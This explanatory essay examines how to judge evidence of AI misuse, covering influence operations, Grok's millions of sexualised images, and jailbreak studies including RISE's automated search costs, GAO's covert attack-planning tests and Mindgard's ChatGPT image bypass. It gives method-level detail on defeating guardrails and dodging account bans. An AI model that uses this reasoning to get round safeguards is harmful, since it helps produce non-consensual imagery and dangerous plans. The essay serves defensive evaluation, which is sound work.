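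Operators also divide the work among several models. Claude couldn't draw the pictures for the Bangladeshi stories, so the operator probably took his 1,500 picture prompts to another company's generator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a probably Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In both cases, the company that reported the misuse could not know whether the second generator refused, complied at once or needed a jailbreak.

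The companies also decide which cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI has a large commercial interest in that debate, which it calls legitimate. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, but outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose this case over others.

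### Three million pictures from Grok

The largest documented case of image misuse involved direct requests. On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users edit photographs of real people with Grok. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that users only had to ask Grok to put someone in a bikini. Elon Musk reposted some early examples, including pictures of himself and Bill Gates.

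The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The newspaper analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and people checked a selection.

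CCDH instead took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million or so images that Grok made over eleven days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled up:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same calculation gives an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample. Sampling error could put the overall total off by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is proportionally less precise because it comes from so few images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI classifier could add to both errors.

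The two estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, Newswav reports, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. Since the two groups used different methods, this agreement is good evidence that the scale is about right.

It is less clear how many of the three million pictures were abusive. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs and could not tell who had consented, according to the Particle.news summary *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some were presumably jokes that people made about themselves, or showed people who were already in swimwear. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 pictures in eleven days.

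X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that. A user blocked on X could therefore switch to that app instead of learning to jailbreak.

### Open models

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off its filters, and no company can see the requests or close the account. Researchers, including Franco and the RISE team, have taken advantage of this when choosing their attacker models.

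People who want sexual images of a particular woman can also download a version of an image model already adapted to draw her. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford, found almost 35,000 publicly available versions adapted to depict particular people, 96% of them women. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. These figures don't show how many people were harmed, because they don't count the pictures made and one person may download many versions. But they do suggest that a large group of users had found a more reliable method than trying to get past a generator's safeguards with prompts.

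Open models are almost entirely missing from Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse reports because neither company can observe their use, so the reports can't show how often propagandists use them. An operator with modest needs, such as 50 short posts praising a minister, could probably manage with an open model. Yet many operators used VPNs, foreign phone numbers and dozens of accounts to reach ChatGPT or Claude. They presumably found the commercial products better or more convenient, in which case banning these operators does make their work harder.

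### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = harm with the tool − harm without it

The second quantity is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same campaign without the tool, but it can't be left out. If the dog's supporters would have printed 500 insulting leaflets anyway and print 600 with the card generator, the generator accounts for 100 leaflets, however offensive the other 500 are.

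A generator seems to add little risk for much hateful and false text, because anybody can write a racist insult and propagandists can copy what they need. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the website of a supposed think tank in Israel that Russian operators promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. Of 36 articles linked to the site's experts, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. The posts got few views. Without ChatGPT, the operators would still have had the think tank, but without some of the fluent posts promoting it.

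More text also doesn't bring more readers. In Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo says that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports him, reporting that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting accounts' popularity seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

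The Iranian journalists are an exception because the writing helped with distribution, since editors decide whom to publish partly by how well a submission reads. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such convincing articles a few years ago. Good human translators could have done the same job, so AI probably made it cheaper to get published rather than making something wholly new possible. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, says the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The security firm Recorded Future (2026) similarly concludes that AI improved Iran's tactics during the conflict without changing its basic strategy.

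The case for a high marginal risk is much stronger when the material targets individuals. The Iranian opposition group in Anthropic's report had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by one activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. A skilled impersonator could do this for one or two people, but keeping up many conversations at once would be very slow. The group also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of people inside Iran, where a government opponent could be arrested if their profile leaked.

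Grok's pictures show how much less work a generator takes than manual editing. People could undress someone in a photograph with ordinary editing software long before 2025. But if a competent editor needs ten minutes per picture, three million pictures would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Nobody would have done that, so nearly all of the pictures probably would not exist without Grok. Each one also adds harm in a way that another insult on a forum does not, since a woman whose photograph nobody would have bothered to edit by hand now has a fake nude in circulation.

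The marginal risk of a jailbreak depends on the user's alternatives. If someone can get the same picture from an open model or a less guarded product, a jailbreak for ChatGPT adds very little harm. It adds more when the guarded product is much better than the alternatives, or when the user has already built a large system around one company's model, as with the Malaysian voter-targeting platform. By the same reasoning, a guardrail on one product prevents less harm while an equally good substitute has no guardrail.

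### Did AI decide an election?

The best-known check of the common prediction that AI fakes would swing the 2024 elections found little support for it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. For each case, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive anyone and what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

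Kapoor and Narayanan found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced a similar fake for no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database featured a hired actor and no AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, a US education group, in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-made ones.

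The database contained only cases that journalists had noticed, so it would have missed private messages and any fake that nobody recognised. The cost comparison also works best for single items. A presidential campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but 1,500 different fakes at that price would cost far more than one man in rural Bangladesh could afford. Still, a fake that changed the result of a US presidential election would have had to reach a great many people, and it's hard to see how nobody would have noticed it.

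The foreign campaigns that companies caught that year are consistent with this. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote articles for five fake news sites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. OpenAI found no evidence that real people had widely shared the material. All this makes the claim that AI decided the 2024 US election very weak, though it doesn't prove that AI had no effect on any voter.

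The 2026 midterms are harder to assess. The Brennan Center's tests measured what the tools could produce, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's main reports on influence operations appeared before Americans voted on 3 November, so neither can show what circulated in the last weeks or whether it changed anything. American politics was a secondary subject in the Iranian operation. Assessing the effect of fakes would require finding out which ones voters saw, how many people believed them, and whether those people voted differently or stayed at home as a result, none of which can be learned by counting AI-made posts.

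### Persuasion without deception

AI may also influence voters more through conversation than through election deepfakes. Two sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views by arguing with them.

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10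 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK across 707 political issues. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

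Neither study needed a jailbreak. The researchers told the models which side to argue for, and the models argued for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a campaign that lost access to a commercial chatbot could build a substitute.

These effects would probably be much smaller in a real campaign. The participants were paid and gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes, whereas most voters would close the window. A shift on a 100-point scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, and opponents can use chatbots too. The marginal risk also depends on what chatbots are compared with. A good human canvasser might persuade people just as well, though no party could afford one for every voter.

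A campaign that used a chatbot this way would break OpenAI's rule against mass campaign messaging. OpenAI would probably have to recognise the campaign from its accounts and message volume, because each reply could pass for an answer to a curious voter.

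## What must a finding show to count as evidence of real-world risk?

Suppose a security firm jailbreaks a company's image generator and gets a realistic picture of a mayoral candidate taking a bribe from a builder. The firm has shown that a guardrail can fail. For such a picture to lose the candidate votes, a rival's supporter would have to repeat the jailbreak on the public product, be able to afford it, and keep an account open long enough to finish. The picture would have to be good enough to fool people, and voters would have to see it and care. If a photo editor could have produced the same picture, the jailbreak added nothing. If the company repairs the weakness within a week, only people who acted before then will have been able to use it.

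Each step needs its own kind of evidence:

| Step | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak works on the product people use | Tests in the ordinary app or website, with the date, version and settings |
| An attacker would pay the cost | A count of all tries, including failed ones, with the money and time they took |
| The provider doesn't stop the account first | Tests on ordinary accounts, with every warning and suspension reported |
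| The output is usable | A check by experts, or by people like the intended audience |
| It adds to what was available | The same task done with open models, editing software or no AI at all |
| It reaches people and affects them | Samples of what circulates, victims' reports, experiments on belief or behaviour |
| The weakness lasts | The same tests repeated after the fix |

The amount of evidence a step needs depends on the harm. A fake nude of a classmate can do serious damage if only three people see it, whereas a fake of a candidate usually needs a large audience. Even a weakness that lasts two weeks can matter if it falls just before an election.

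Kharlapenko and colleagues tested image generators through the API, which developers use to build their own products. They left out Midjourney because it has no public API suited to controlled tests. ChatGPT checks each request before the image model receives it, so a jailbreak that works through the API may fail in the app, or the other way round.

Evidence of reach has to come from real users. According to Malwarebytes, reporters who tested Grok got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts and, five days later, from 29 of 43. Those tests show what Grok would do if somebody asked. The non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts in which people asked Grok for images, and 20,000 of the images, 53% of which it classed as explicit. This is much better evidence of misuse because the requests came from ordinary users, though it doesn't show how many people saw each image.

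### What does one success cost?

RISE, Kharlapenko and colleagues' search program, provides enough detail for a rough calculation. On GPT-Image-2, 3.27% of requests produced a picture that people confirmed as explicit nudity once the program was reusing its best strategies. With three pictures per request, the average cost of one success was

1 ÷ 0.0327 ≈ 31 requests, or about 92 pictures.

The search that found the strategies had used 2,500 pictures. At an assumed price of five cents per picture, someone who already had the strategies would pay about $4.60 per success. Running the search first would add $125 to the total.

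These are averages, and an unlucky attacker would need more requests. With 31 requests, the chance of at least one success is only 64%. To be 95% sure of a success, the attacker would need about 90 requests, or 270 pictures. These figures treat requests as independent, but requests that share a strategy are not, so a run of failures could last longer.

The calculation also assumes the attacker will accept any picture that breaks the rule. If only one success in ten shows the scene the attacker wants, the average number of pictures needed rises to about 917, which would cost $46. Sorting the results would take little effort, because the automated judge flagged only 5.06% of requests and people confirmed about two in three of those.

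Adding the full $125 overstates the cost for someone who wants just one picture. The search itself produced a confirmed violation in 1.52% of requests, or about one per 197 pictures. If those successes had been spread evenly, the attacker could have stopped after spending about $10. They probably came mostly towards the end, once the strategies had improved, so the real figure is likely to be higher. These sums exclude the work of writing and testing the criterion, and of labelling about 1,300 pictures to check the judges. But Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release the code and most of their criteria, so later users would not have to repeat much of that work.

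At these prices, cost would deter few attackers. A bigger obstacle may be that the provider notices the activity and closes the account. The search sends more than 800 requests, nearly all of them failed attempts at nudity, which is an unusual pattern for an image generator customer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Kharlapenko and colleagues' main results count pictures and successes, so they don't show how soon a provider would notice an ordinary customer doing the same thing. An attacker can open new accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did, but each one adds to the cost.

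The calculation also leaves out how much the picture is worth to an attacker. Few people would pay even $5 for a nude picture of an invented woman when open models make them for nothing. RISE's result is good evidence that attackers can cheaply defeat a guardrail that was expensive to build, but the harm would depend on whether they used the method for something they can't easily get elsewhere.

### A test that checked whether the output would work

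Most jailbreak studies stop when a judge decides that the output breaks a rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, went further in its covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These were the four most-used platforms in April 2026, according to usage statistics. The tests were about planning physical attacks, so they aren't evidence about racist pictures or election fakes, but other testers could copy much of the design.

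GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts and randomly assigned each platform to one. In every test, the platform's guardrails refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

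This is strong evidence that the output was usable and that the weakness was in products people use. The time required is also clear, although GAO notes that it could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The evidence about account suspensions is less clear, because GAO's summary table combines refusals, removals and suspensions in one row. It doesn't show which platforms suspended anyone or how much suspensions slowed the investigators.

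According to GAO's online summary, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it in hours, when the job would otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is more useful than a claim that the information was dangerous, because it identifies what the attacker gains, which is time. Measuring that gain properly would take a second group of testers doing the same task without AI.

GAO ran the test only once on each platform, ABC News reports. Either a platform that fails almost every time or one that fails one time in ten could easily fail a single test, so the results can't rank the four companies. The combined results are more informative. If every platform had the same chance of failing, and that chance was below about 47%, all four would fail, as they did, less than 5% of the time.

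The results also give little indication of how long the weaknesses lasted. GAO ran its tests in the spring and released the results on 18 November. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards in the meantime. Repeating the tests just before publication would have shown how much difference the improvements made.

To copy this design for the mayoral election, testers would open ordinary accounts with the most popular image generators. They would randomly assign each generator to produce either fake ballot fraud or the cat with the sardines, and run each task many times. Election officials and local reporters would then look at the results mixed in with real photographs and say which ones they believed. Another team would try to make the same pictures with an open model and a photo editor. This would cost far more than having a language model score the pictures,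 which is probably why so few people do it.

### When has a company fixed a jailbreak?

The testing firm Mindgard twice reported ways to get prohibited images from ChatGPT in the first half of 2026, and both times it said OpenAI's fix had failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Mindgard finds a way to get sexualised pictures of invented and real people |
| 28 January | It reports the method to OpenAI |
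| 19 February | It publishes the finding |
| May | It reports a second method, which produces violent and sexual pictures, and gets an automated reply |
| Mid-June | The BBC contacts OpenAI, which adds safeguards. Mindgard says that small changes to the prompt still work |
| 14 July | Mindgard says it is still waiting for a satisfactory fix, and that the prompt also works on Grok |

The first three dates come from Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). According to the BBC's investigation, republished by Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, OpenAI said it had fixed the January method too, but the researchers then showed the BBC a new picture made with a different approach.

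The evidence for the first step is good. Mindgard used the public version of ChatGPT, and BBC journalists saw how the researchers prompted it and what it produced. But neither the BBC nor Mindgard's July follow-up, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, gives a success rate, so it is hard to interpret a failed attempt by someone else using the same prompt.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when the journalists tried Mindgard's prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it had a video of the prompt working that weekend. Both accounts could be true. If a prompt works once in 20 tries, someone who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing only refusals. For the same reason, the claim that a jailbreak still works is weak unless the tester reports how often it succeeds.

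A fix can also be useful without being complete. Suppose a prompt for mocking cats works half the time. After the card company repairs the weakness, the tester tries 40 new versions of the prompt five times each and gets one insulting picture. The success rate has fallen from one in two to one in 200, but the tester can truthfully report that a variant still works. The company has tested only the original wording, so its report that the prompt no longer works is also true. To measure how much the repair helped, the tester could write a set of variants beforehand, keep them from the company, and run them all the same number of times before and after the repair.

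Mindgard thinks OpenAI added a simple filter for this kind of prompt without changing the model's underlying tendencies. That fits OpenAI's statement that it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but an outsider can't see which part of the system changed.

OpenAI's own tests don't settle Mindgard's claim either. Its September report on ChatGPT Images 2.5 compares the two new models with the previous version on a fixed list of prompts. In the violence and gore category, 1.93% of prompts would have delivered a prohibited picture on the old version, 0.64% on one new model and 1.93% on the other. Across all categories, the rate was 1.64% on the old version, and 1.09% and 1.41% on the new models. None of these differences was statistically significant. Even a clear improvement would not settle the claim, because one prompt could work nearly every time even if the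 average over many prompts were low.

The second prompt didn't specify a subject, and the gory and sexual scenes came from ChatGPT. Someone who wants to humiliate a particular colleague or discredit a candidate has little use for a random picture of a crime scene. The January method was more worrying in this respect because it worked with real people's faces.

The prompt could harm the person who types it, though. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called it "perfectly innocent-looking", which suggests that users might see these pictures by accident. In its follow-up, Mindgard acknowledges that the prompt asked for output without restrictions, which makes that seem less likely. Still, the prompt differed by only a word or two from one that people were already sharing for fun. OpenAI could check its records to see whether anyone else had entered the same wording.

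### Haize Labs and the missing rates

Haize Labs, a start-up founded by Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li, launched in June 2024, announcing that its software could jailbreak AI systems automatically. *The Washington Post* and *VentureBeat* covered the launch. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, a retelling of the press coverage, reports jailbreaks of the video generator Pika, ChatGPT, DALL·E and an unidentified program for writing code. These systems reportedly produced violent and sexual content, instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and help with automating cyberattacks. Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of the *VentureBeat* article, gives the total as "dozens of models" across text, images, video, audio and code.

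The company posted a selection of examples on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Get Haized*, Starlog's review of the examples, found that the collection gave no success rates and described how the software generated its prompts only in general terms, such as "fuzzing" (bombarding a program with varied inputs) and "optimization". The collection didn't always give the prompt or the model version for its pictures, videos and recordings.

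Haize Labs published some of its methods on its blog. In one post, it explained how to make Zou and colleagues' gradient method run 38 times faster. In another, it explained how to build an automated red-teaming program with DSPy, a framework from Stanford University, and it released code for the program. Both posts are about language models, and the gradient method runs only on open ones. Haize Labs did not explain in either post where the pictures and videos came from.

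The publicity therefore showed that several well-known products had each failed at least once, but not how often they failed or how much the software had contributed. "Dozens" could mean 30 models out of 30 or 30 out of 300. Some of the failures may not have needed a clever search. In Miao and colleagues' tests from the same year, for instance, Pika filtered only the request and never checked the finished video. Haize Labs would have had to try plain requests as well and report how often they worked to show that its software found anything an ordinary user wouldn't.

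None of this means the examples were fake or the software was poor. A collection of examples can be very useful to a developer, who can run each one and fix any fault it reveals. Readers of the news coverage, however, had to judge the size of the problem from a handful of its worst cases.

### Who profits from an alarming result?

Mindgard and Haize Labs both sell protection against the failures they publicise. The Haize Labs home page (2025) offered tools to judge, test, monitor and improve a customer's AI system. Mindgard's article about Grok and ChatGPT lists the need for "independent AI red teaming" among its main lessons and ends by offering a free checklist. White Circle, which employs Kharlapenko and colleagues, sells similar protection.

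The main danger is selective reporting. A firm that tests ten products and breaks one can publicize that one and has no commercial reason to describe the other nine. If it gives each product 1,000 tries and each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a violation, it will break about six of the ten, and it could report each under the headline "AI generator jailbroken". Fabrication is less likely, because a developer can check a report against its own system and a firm that fabricated results would soon lose customers.

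Developers that test their own models have the opposite interest, since a low failure rate helps them sell the product. They also pay many of the outside testers. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the testing firm Irregular, and Anthropic was an early client of Haize Labs. A tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its public criticism of the client. GAO doesn't sell testing or generators, which is one advantage of its study.

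Some specialists think jailbreaking gets too much attention. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, writes that researchers take pride in jailbreaks and that the press rewards them for it. The group says, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking, and we cannot (entirely) disagree!" But it agrees only in part, and goes on to discuss the risks of weak safeguards.

Testers with something to sell could make their results much more convincing by announcing in advance which products they will test and how many times they will try each one, then publishing every result. Journalists can also help by trying prompts themselves and reporting any refusals, as Axios did even though it had an exclusive story and an incentive to dramatize it.

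### What should testers publish?

Publishing a working prompt lets anyone check a tester's claim, but it also lets anyone use the prompt. Testers have handled this problem differently. Haize Labs released working examples but no success rates. The BBC and Mindgard described the pictures but left out the prompt. GAO redacted the details of its plans, didn't reveal which platform produced each plan, and shared its findings with the companies that asked. In the RISE paper, Kharlapenko and colleagues report their method and success rates but withhold the prompts, the strategies and the unsafe pictures, and they say they are coordinating with the affected companies before publication.

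Much of what a reader needs to judge the risk, such as the number of tries and the result for plain requests, wouldn't help an attacker, because it doesn't show what to type. Haize Labs left this information out, though it released more dangerous material.

Some information is useful to both researchers and attackers. Other researchers need RISE's search method to reproduce its results, but an attacker could also run it. Withholding the strategies it finds still helps, because an attacker would have to run the search to get them. Those strategies lose their value once a company repairs the weakness, but attackers can use a published method to look for the next one. The method is therefore riskier to release in the long run, though developers also need it to test their repairs.

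Sceptical readers need someone they trust to check what the tester doesn't publish. The tester could give a university or public body the full record, including failed attempts, and let it rerun a random sample on a fresh account. The university or public body would then publish the success rates and keep the prompts secret. Such a check would have settled most of the disagreement over Grok in a day.

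### Should developers wait for evidence of harm?

Many people would say that a jailbreak matters before anyone has established every step between it and real harm, because waiting for proof of harm means waiting until people have been hurt. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argues that companies should have to repair such weaknesses before they release an advanced model. Its article *Researchers find a new covert technique to jailbreak language models* points out that nobody knows who found and used a loophole before the researchers did.

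By the time anyone could estimate the reach of Grok's pictures, there were about three million of them. Much simpler evidence would have justified acting earlier, since a single request on an ordinary account was enough to show that Grok would produce a picture of a stranger undressed. The request cost almost nothing, the output was usable, and some people would obviously want it.

Companies could not meet a rule that they repair every jailbreak before release if, as seems likely, no model can resist them all. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a news report to that effect during a dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The US government had cut off access to the model with an export control directive, apparently because it had learned of a jailbreak. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique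 found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if its account is right, the jailbreak that apparently led the government to cut off every user revealed almost nothing new.

How much evidence a developer should require depends on what it plans to do in response. Suppose that blocking a reported prompt would also stop 50 harmless cards, and that the jailbreak, if it works as reported, would produce 1,000 insulting ones. If blocking a harmless card is as bad as producing an insulting one, the developer should block the prompt if it thinks the report has more than a 5% chance of being right. Withdrawing the whole generator might stop 100,000 harmless cards, so it would not be worthwhile even if the report were certainly right. The calculation would give very different results if the jailbreak produced material about weapons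 instead of insults.

Developers can also find much of the missing evidence. An outside tester can't tell whether anyone else has used a jailbreak, but a company that keeps records of requests can search them for the same pattern and see which accounts used it and what they received. That would at least partly answer the Center for AI Policy's question about who found a jailbreak first. But someone at the company has to read the tester's report. In May, OpenAI sent Mindgard only an automated reply.
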